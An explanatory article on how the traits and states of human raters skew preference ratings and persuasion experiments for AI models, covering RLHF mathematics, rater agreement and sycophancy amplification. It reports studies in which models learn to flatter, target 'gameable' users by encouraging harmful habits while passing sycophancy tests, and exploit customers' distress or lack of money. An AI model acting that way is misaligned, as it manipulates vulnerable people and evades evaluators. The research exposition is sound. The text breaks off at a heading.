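# How the traits of human judges skew persuasion tests and preference ratings of AI models

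## Where human judgment enters the measurement of AI models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to requests. A computer can check some replies, such as the answer to a sum or a piece of software that has tests to pass. No similarly simple check can show whether an explanation is clear or whether a conversation about immigration misled someone. Developers and researchers ask people to judge such questions. They also use other AI models as judges, then compare the models' judgments with people's.

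People do three jobs in the measurement of AI models. Some read two answers and say which they prefer. Some talk to a model in experiments, and researchers record their opinions before and after. Others try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, or read transcripts and mark the harmful parts. A judge, in the broad sense, is anyone who does any of this work, and a rater is a judge who scores or compares a model's outputs. The results depend on who the judges are, because different people might have preferred the other answer or kept their original opinions.

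### From one choice to a trained model

A preference rating records which of two or more answers a rater preferred. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up her cold and asks how to get some before the weekend. The rater sees two answers. Answer A offers sympathy and explains how to book a same-day appointment. Answer B explains that antibiotics do not work on the viruses that cause colds, and lists the symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor. The rater clicks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early projects used an eight-point scale with no middle, which ruled out ties. Training usually uses only the rater's choice and discards the strength of the preference.

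Answer A is an example of sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering the user where correction or qualification is called for.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper about the purpose of raters, describes how developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers. If several raters saw the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses a large collection of choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. It can score any answer, including those no rater has seen. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. The developer then adjusts the original language model to produce answers with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning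 from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the ratings.

If enough raters choose answer A in cases like this one, the trained model will tend to offer the next user sympathy and an appointment. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the model learns from the less wrong of the two. The score also combines many influences, so no one can tell from it alone how much came from the answer and how much from the rater. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length among these influences, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the screen.

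### One persuasion experiment

A persuasion effect is the change in belief, attitude or choice that a model's message or conversation causes. To measure it, researchers need to know what the same people would have thought or chosen without it. They can't observe this directly, so they randomly assign people to two groups and use the group without the message or conversation as a comparison.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI models changed people's political opinions, in a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant read a political statement and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, a model then tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position over two to ten turns. The average conversation took seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive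 conversation. Both groups then rated their agreement again, and the researchers subtracted the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's.

In an invented example, both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 61, and the control group ends at 52. Opinion in the treatment group rises by 11 points, but the persuasion effect is 9, after subtracting the 2 points that the control group rose without anyone trying to persuade it. The actual effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

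The size of an effect also depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group, a quarter of the participants, chatted with a model about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned chatbots, so merely using one might have changed opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also gave its control group a chat about a neutral topic such as recycling. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used a tougher comparison. Its control participants turned over information cards that favoured one side, just as the model did. The results therefore measure how much more a model moves people than slanted written material does. In one of the health comparisons, the cards strengthened people's existing leanings more often than the model did.

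Some tests ask people to judge whether a message is persuasive instead of measuring whether it changes their minds. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers read two replies to someone's stated opinion and picked the one they thought more likely to change that person's mind. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues treat such judgments as a proxy for persuasion, since a reader can call a message convincing without changing their mind. The task is closer in form to a preference rating than to a persuasion experiment, and a trait that affects one need not affect the other.

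### Searching for harm and flagging it

A red team is a group of people who try to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults. The same workers may also do ordinary rating. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build values into their models, quotes Anthropic, the company behind Claude, as saying that its data workers select preferred outputs, score outputs against various criteria and test models adversarially.

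Other judges read a model's output and flag problems. The DeepMind study used such judges to help measure manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them reasons. Akbulut and colleagues defined eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. They gathered 5,401 labels from crowdworkers, and more from experts and their own team. They used these labels to check the accuracy of an AI model, which then labelled the study's conversations about public policy. The model found cues in 30.3% of responses where the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use them, and in 8.8% where they had given it only a hidden goal. These percentages still depend indirectly on human judgment, because if all the human labellers had overlooked some form of guilt-tripping, the check would not have exposed the omission.

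A persuasion effect is not in itself evidence of manipulation, because participants persuaded by a sound argument count the same as those who gave in to pressure. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their beliefs.

### Who the judges are

Crowdworkers, who take small paid jobs through websites, did much of the early rating work. Anthropic recruited its first raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later on Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* reports that these raters all worked in the US, that 68% were White, that about 80% were 45 or younger and that more than 70% had a university education. Persuasion researchers draw on a similar pool. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found their participants on Prolific, a site for paid studies.

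Contractors do much of the steadier work. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. These workers served large technology companies through chains of intermediaries and earned a median of $15 an hour.

Specialists now make up a large part of the workforce that produces AI training data. Mercor, a start-up that sells this data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers for part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A competitor, Scale AI, claims to have signed up more than 700,000 graduates, according to an article excerpted by beSpacific. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found that the workers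 also include people who had lost corporate jobs, underemployed writers, and recent holders of advanced degrees facing a bad job market. These accounts cover all kinds of training data, of which preference ratings are only a part.

Ordinary users also judge models, often without thinking of it as work. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have a thumbs-up button. Volunteers vote on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that shows answers from two different models side by side. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, object that Arena's voters select themselves and stay anonymous, so nobody knows whom they represent. All three work for Prolific, which has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. They instead paid 23,404 people in the US and UK, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics,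 to compare models in conversation.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these people supplied the ratings for the most widely used models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model had come with its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

### Traits, states and random error

A rater trait is a fairly stable feature of a judge, such as age, expertise, political belief or chronic loneliness. A rater state is a temporary condition during the work, such as fatigue, boredom or distress after an hour of reading violent material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes both from random error, such as a misclick or a nearly arbitrary choice between two answers of almost equal merit.

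Random errors, traits and states affect results differently when a developer collects more ratings. Random errors fall in both directions and largely cancel. The effect of a trait does not cancel if the pool of judges has more of it than the public does, because more ratings from the same pool only give a more precise picture of that pool. The effect of a state can also persist. If a whole team works late on distressing material, its members' choices may all drift in one direction, and averaging them preserves the drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this last possibility as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and do not claim to have found it in any particular model. A developer can deal with a state by changing the shift, but dealing with a trait requires recruiting or weighting people differently.

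Some ratings that look like random error can distort results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked about something on which they have none. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A shift that large in the average suggests that the errors did not cancel out.

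### Values, accuracy and susceptibility

The rater comparing the two answers about antibiotics might pick answer A, the sycophantic one, for different reasons. She may know that antibiotics do not cure colds but think that a sick person deserves comfort before correction, which is a difference in values. She may not know this and so mistake A for the more useful answer, which is a problem of accuracy. Or she may have known it when she sat down, but A's warmth and confidence talked her out of it. This is susceptibility, because the model she was judging changed what she believed.

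Whether a rater's choice counts as a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from her. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case any departure from the designers' view is an error. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a model should behave. Unusual values are a defect in the first role but legitimate in the third, while ignorance of medicine, for example, is harder to excuse in any of them.

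Judges' susceptibility to persuasion affects each kind of test differently. In a persuasion experiment, it is part of what researchers want to measure, and leaving out easily persuaded people would make a model look safer than it is. In a preference rating, it distorts the result. It may be an even bigger problem when judges are asked to detect manipulation, because those whom a manipulative model wins over are the least likely to report it.

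### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how much more often raters give the same judgment than they would by chance. In an invented example, two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 prefers A** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Rater 1 prefers B** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

If two raters each compare 100 pairs of answers, and one picks answer A 60% of the time and the other 55%, they would agree on about 51 pairs by choosing at random at those rates (0.60 × 0.55 plus 0.40 × 0.45). Cohen's kappa is their agreement beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. If they agree on 75 pairs, kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same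 idea to any number of raters and handles missing ratings. The correction matters most for rare labels. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers as harmful will agree on about 90% of them, nearly always because neither flagged the answer.

Low agreement between raters suggests careless work only if there is a right answer. Coyne notes that there is no reason to expect agreement when raters represent a divided public. High agreement does not prove that raters are right either, since those who share a background or work under the same poor conditions can make the same mistake.

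### Moderators

Prior opinion was a moderator in the UK experiments, meaning a characteristic of participants that changes the size of an experimental effect. Hackenburg and colleagues report an average effect of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Part of that gap may come from the scale's upper limit, since a person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points.

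A moderator is harder to establish than an overall effect. If a study's participants split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups' effects is twice as uncertain as the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many participants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in which a chat platform worked arguments about universal basic income into people's conversations, had this problem. Effects looked larger among the platform's heaviest users, but most of the differences between subgroups were not statistically significant.

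A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself show that group membership moderates the model's effect. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but those tests pooled the experimental conditions within each country. They therefore compare how often people changed their minds or took an action, not how much the model increased those rates.

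Even when researchers accurately measure how a chatbot's effect varies with a trait, they may not know whether the trait causes the difference. They can assign conversations at random, but not loneliness or expertise. If lonely participants responded more strongly to a chatbot, the reason might be their loneliness, their age, their health or the hours they already spend talking to chatbots.

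## Formal models and simulations of how rater differences change a score

Developers usually fit a single reward model to the choices of many raters, without data on who made each choice. Simple algebra can show how much a group of unusual raters would change the resulting scores, but finding out whether such a group exists takes research with real people.

### One score for many raters

With r for an answer's reward, the score that the reward model gives it, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

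P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters choose A 50% of the time when the two rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Conversely, if raters choose A a fraction p of the time, the gap between the rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

This assumes that one pair of rewards describes everybody. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk drop that assumption and let the rewards differ with the rater's state, s. A rater in state s prefers A with probability p_s, and the reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data:

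average p = sum over s of (share of ratings made in state s) × p_s

They meant this average for passing states such as distress, but it also applies to traits if s stands for a kind of rater. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people whose rate of choosing A is δ higher than everyone else's, those people raise the average by f × δ.

Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a plain one. Twenty per cent of raters choose the flattering answer 90% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 45% of the time. The flattering answer wins 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 54% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.54 / 0.46), or about +0.16. Without the minority, it would win 45%, and the gap would be about −0.20. The flattering answer would score higher than the plain one whenever the minority made up more than a ninth of the raters.

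The gap of +0.16 does not describe any rater in the pool. Separate fits would give a gap of +2.20 for the minority and −0.20 for the majority. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, also objects that pooling fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one.

RLHF then trains the model on this gap, with a penalty of strength beta for moving away from its original behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of giving one answer instead of another are the original odds multiplied by exp(gap / beta). The table assumes a beta of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

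| | With the minority | Without the minority |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparisons won by the flattering answer** | 54% | 45% |
| **Reward gap** | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| **Odds multiplied by** | 4.97 | 0.13 |
| **Flattering answers after training** | 83% | 12% |

With beta at 1, the trained model would flatter 54% of the time, as often as the raters chose flattery. A beta of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, which would turn a 54–46 split in the raters' choices into an 83–17 split in the model's answers. This would happen even if every rater had good reasons for their choices.

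The original model matters too. If it flattered only 10% of the time before training, the gap of +0.16 would raise that to 36%.

Real training does not reach this ideal end point. It also involves a huge number of possible answers, and a reward model fits each pair only approximately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same multiplier and caution that the size of the effect still has to be measured in real systems.

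### More ratings from the same pool

With 100 independent ratings, the 54% result has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 10,000 ratings the margin shrinks to 1 point, but the estimate still describes only this pool of raters. If a fifth of the model's users also favour flattery this strongly, 54% is an accurate average. If only a twentieth of them do, the right figure is about 47%, so the developer's estimate is about 7 points too high despite its small margin of error.

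More ratings won't reveal the minority either. A 54% result could come from a pool in which everyone is nearly indifferent, or from one in which 54% always choose flattery and 46% never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that one cannot identify the mixture of preferences from pairwise choices alone. Raters would have to rank three or more answers at a time. Recording who made each choice would also help, since a developer could see that some raters pick flattery twice as often as others. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets do not reliably include rater identities.

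The margins of error above assume that raters err independently. If they err together, each additional rating adds less information. The usual correction is

effective number of ratings = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of ratings from a group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. At a ρ of 0 the ratings are independent, and at 1 they are copies of one another. With 1,000 ratings and a ρ of only 0.05, the effective number is about 20. The margin of error on the 54% then grows from 3 points to 22.

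Enlarging the group hardly helps, because the effective number of ratings can never exceed 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.05, even a million ratings count as only about 20 independent ones. Splitting the work among unconnected groups helps more. Five separate teams of 200, each with the same ρ, would provide the equivalent of about 91 independent ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with a higher ρ of 0.1, in which 1,000 raters working in clusters of 200 provide the equivalent of about 48. They chose these values for illustration, and nobody has directly measured ρ among the people who rate answers for RLHF, so the true loss could be much smaller.

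Correlation makes a result less certain without changing its expected value, which stays at 54% in the example for any value of ρ. Recruiting more independent teams therefore reduces the uncertainty but does not remove a bias towards flattery that every team shares.

### Which differences cancel

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out when disagreements between raters do not harm the ranking of answers. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

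Suppose that each rater's opinion of an answer is the average opinion plus a personal quirk, such as a like or dislike of bullet points. If the quirks are independent from one answer to the next and equally spread out for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to the raters, apart from some unusual distributions of quirks. Flattery breaks the equal-spread condition if it divides raters more than plain answers do, as it does in the worked example.

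Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the reward model instead ranks answers by Borda count, a method from voting theory in which an answer's position depends on how often, on average, raters would choose it over the alternatives. The method takes no direct account of how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. A few users come from poor families and would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 points to a poor student and −1 to a richer one, and that 20% of users are poor. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of +1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to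 leave it out.

The minority that likes flattery got the result it preferred and the poor students did not, although both make up a fifth of the raters. Most raters in the flattery example were close to indifferent, so a consistent minority could decide the result. The richer students were consistent themselves, so they outvoted the poorer students, whose choices counted no more however strongly they felt.

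Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the poor students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. This weighting would also require a measure of how strongly raters feel, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes to get from how long they take to choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pairwise choices alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

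They also tested the idea on real ratings from Anthropic. Some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, so this difference came from their instructions, not their personalities. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of ratings and tested both models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, and the one trained on harmlessness ratings did so in 4%. A third model, trained on both sets without labels to distinguish them, preferred it in 25%.

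### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how a bias in raters' choices affects a model's behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

Their main theorem is that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with exp(reward / beta) across the answers the original model would give. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases agreement if agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. (Shapira and colleagues use beta for the inverse of what is called beta here.) The change is small if the original model almost always corrects the user, since training then has few agreeing answers to promote.

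When training pressure is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones.

Strong pressure can give the opposite result, because the exponential gives rare high scores very large weight. Suppose that every correcting answer has a reward of 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 1. The agreeing answers have the lower mean, 0.1, so a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall. If the model is equally likely to agree or correct before training and beta is 1, agreement does fall slightly, to 49%. If beta is 0.1, agreement rises to more than 99%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are those with a reward of 1.

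The mean gap depends on how raters judge comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose agreement in each such pair and average them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, the mean gap has the same sign as this average. If the fit is imperfect, a large enough bias among raters still produces a positive gap.

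An agreeing answer can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. If raters choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds are slightly negative, because the large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the small wins in the other nine. When training pressure is weak, raters who occasionally and decisively reject terrible flattery can therefore offset a mild general preference for it.

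Shapira and colleagues then looked for reward gaps in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentatively suggested wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

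The researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple substitute for training. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the gaps predicted. This is good evidence that differences in reward affect a model's behaviour. The experiment did not examine who had supplied the ratings or why some reward models favoured agreement, so the link from raters to reward rests on the mathematics.

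### People who rate answers to their own prompts

A rater who rewards a model for agreeing with a user may be putting kindness first or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes have a large effect, it should be largest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Suppose one person in ten thinks antibiotics cure colds. An independent rater of a request for antibiotics has a one in ten chance of sharing the mistake, while the person who wrote the request very probably shares it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that a model trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than one trained on ratings from other people.

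They did not test this. A fair test would collect both kinds of rating for the same prompts and answers, because people who write their own prompts may also choose different subjects and know more about them. That knowledge could work against the conjecture, because someone who asks about her own job may spot an error that an outsider would miss. The conjecture matters because thumbs-up buttons and sites such as Arena collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

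### Models that can recognise the rater

These calculations all assume that the model cannot distinguish between kinds of rater and so must answer them all the same way. A chatbot that learns from its own users may be able to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

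In their main test of targeting, the model played a therapist to users with problems such as gambling, smoking and theft. A language model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the therapist on them, and repeated the process with fresh conversations. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit. Each user had a short profile, and gameable users' profiles included traits such as a tendency to follow suggestions without question.

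Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this, because the model could behave differently with each group. In the worked example, it could act on a gap of +2.20 with one group and −0.20 with the other, instead of +0.16 with everybody. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the change.

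Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on the pool as a whole. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who talk with the model before rating it, since their messages may reveal something about them. Asking people to rate answers to their own prompts could therefore make them easier to exploit, even if the conjecture about agreement is false.

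The simulation had no real users, and the researchers wrote the gameable users' weakness into the instructions for the model that played them. They describe some of their settings as unrealistic. They aimed to show that targeting can emerge and did not estimate how often it does.

The result for 2% of users also came from profiles that made it nearly obvious who was gameable. In follow-up tests, Williams and colleagues made the clues less obvious and made half of the users gameable. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target gameable users even faster than before. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with others. Williams and colleagues expect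 these figures to depend on how many users are gameable, since a harmful reply will probably be disliked if most users are not gameable and the model cannot tell which ones are. Gameable users who are rare and have no visible marker should therefore be much safer than the result for 2% of users suggests.

### Later tests with real users and newer models

Later studies have tested parts of this process, but none of those described here trained a model on real users' feedback and then compared how it treated vulnerable people with how it treated others.

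*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to studying the training step. Meta's chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart, which they did on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers, who work at Meta, trained a reward model to predict hearts, raising the share of examples with hearts to 10%, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with users assigned at random, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them none. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

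Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and that version also began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. So a signal from a tiny share of messages changed how the model responded to everyone. Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so we don't know whether lonely people, for instance, left the hearts or responded most to the change.

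*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots for engaging conversation, reports a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers.

A bias in user feedback does not always reach the reward model, however. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions and moral judgments. Users who rated these conversations gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers then tested one of the reward models that Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such behaviour,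 generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. This selection neither substantially increased nor reduced the behaviour. The prompts were artificial. The users also rated whole conversations, so it is unknown whether they would have liked a more careful answer just as much.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used instructions instead of training to examine whether current models exploit a weakness that a customer mentions. Fifteen models played customer-service assistants with a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards an option they would not otherwise have recommended. Twelve exploited the customer's distress or shortage of money. In one example, an assistant urged a customer to take a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund because money was tight.

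The effect varied by weakness. To isolate each one, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who mentioned it with customers who said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Across the study's nine open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know a lot. Customers who said they had nobody in their life to talk to fared no differently from their counterparts.

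## Persuasion experiments: prior beliefs, confidence, expertise and thinking style

Jiang and colleagues measured how models treated customers who mentioned a weakness, not how real customers would respond. Persuasion experiments measure people's responses, and many also record what participants believed beforehand, how much they knew about the subject and how much they enjoy thinking hard. The results give some idea of which judges a model would sway most easily, but they are less reliable evidence of that than of whether models persuade people at all.

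### Why traits are harder to test than messages

Researchers can randomly assign the conversations people have, but not their traits. So if experts change their minds less than novices, the reason may be their age, income or self-confidence rather than their expertise.

Testing whether a trait changes how much people are persuaded also takes at least four times as many participants as testing the overall effect, unless the difference between groups is larger than that effect. Real differences are often smaller. If 400 people are just enough to detect the overall effect, detecting a difference half as large as that effect takes 6,400, or nearly 18,000 if only one participant in ten has the trait.

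Most studies test several traits at once, which produces false alarms. If ten unrelated traits make no difference, a study that tests each at the usual 5% threshold still has a 40% chance of finding a "significant" difference for at least one. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they then miss more real differences.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) seems to contain one of these false alarms, a result suggesting that women are easier to persuade than men. AI models argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and in one experiment the conversations reduced women's belief by 8.3 points more than men's on a scale from 0 to 100. If sex made no difference, a gap that large would turn up only about three times in a thousand. But the paper's other experiment showed no such gap, and neither did two earlier experiments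 that used the same method.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Most persuasion experiments concern opinions, so they cannot show whether a participant who changed her mind made a mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues instead used questions with known answers, in four experiments that produced 3,563 conversations.

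Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool (it falls). People got only about half of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

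The third experiment, with 420 psychology students, gives the clearest results. In the first four conversations, each student's assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Half of the students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation, the test, was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and every assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

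| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **Feedback after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |

Each figure comes from about 50 students, so the margins of error are more than 10 points and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The gap certainly doesn't suggest that students had grown warier of an assistant that had misled them four times in a row.

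Students who received feedback learned which assistants to trust, but they relied on that knowledge even when an assistant's behaviour changed. When an assistant with a perfect record gave a wrong answer, two-thirds of the students it advised switched to that answer from one they had been almost certain of.

Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposed answer. In the final round, these hints persuaded 17% of students, while conversations persuaded 42%. With feedback, hints from a reliable source persuaded 25% and hints from an unreliable one persuaded 6%, so a good record helps even a source that gives no reasons.

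Students gave in far more often when they were unsure of their answers. In the first two experiments, with 251 students, the final conversation was about the question each student felt least sure of. Without feedback, assistants persuaded 90% of students after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. With feedback, the figures were 95% and 61%. Students who received feedback on the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still took its advice.

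In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited older participants from Prolific, compared a newer model with human advisers, and gave all participants feedback. After four right answers, the model persuaded 90% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 55% when only two of the four had been right. For human advisers, a perfect record made little difference (51% against 45%). In the first conversation, before it had any record, the model already persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. People seem to start with a lot of trust in AI models and lose it only when they learn of mistakes.

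The conversations were short, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Still, the conditions without feedback resemble preference rating, where the rater usually has no answer key. If raters react as these students did, a run of errors will not make them warier.

### Confidence helps people who are right

Jones and colleagues found that confident participants were harder to persuade, and that how much harder depended on whether they were right. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record did not indicate whether it was now telling the truth. From these they estimated how often a model would persuade the participant.

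| Participant's initial confidence | Participant wrong, model argues for the truth | Participant right, model argues for a falsehood | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| **90%** | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

When people were 50% confident in their answer, the model could talk them into a wrong answer as easily as into a right one. At 90% confidence, people who were right were much harder to mislead, but people who were wrong were almost as easy to correct as at 50%. This is probably because people who are confident and right often know why they are right, and can use that knowledge to find the flaw in a false argument.

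The results for one-line hints fit this explanation, because a hint contains no argument to find a flaw in. In the early rounds of the third experiment, among students who received no feedback, conversations succeeded 81% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%.

The model's own behavior may explain part of the truth's advantage. The model gave up and admitted the truth in 8% of conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, and almost never gave up in the others. Leaving out the conversations where it gave up reduced the truth's overall advantage to just below statistical significance, but strengthened the link between that advantage and confidence. The model may also argue better for the answer it would have given if asked neutrally, which was usually the true one.

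This does not mean that a developer should recruit confident judges. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. These were to some extent trick questions, and confidence may be a better guide on familiar topics. But confidence protected people only when they were right, and even then falsehoods persuaded them an estimated 60% of the time.

### How the make-up of a panel changes the score

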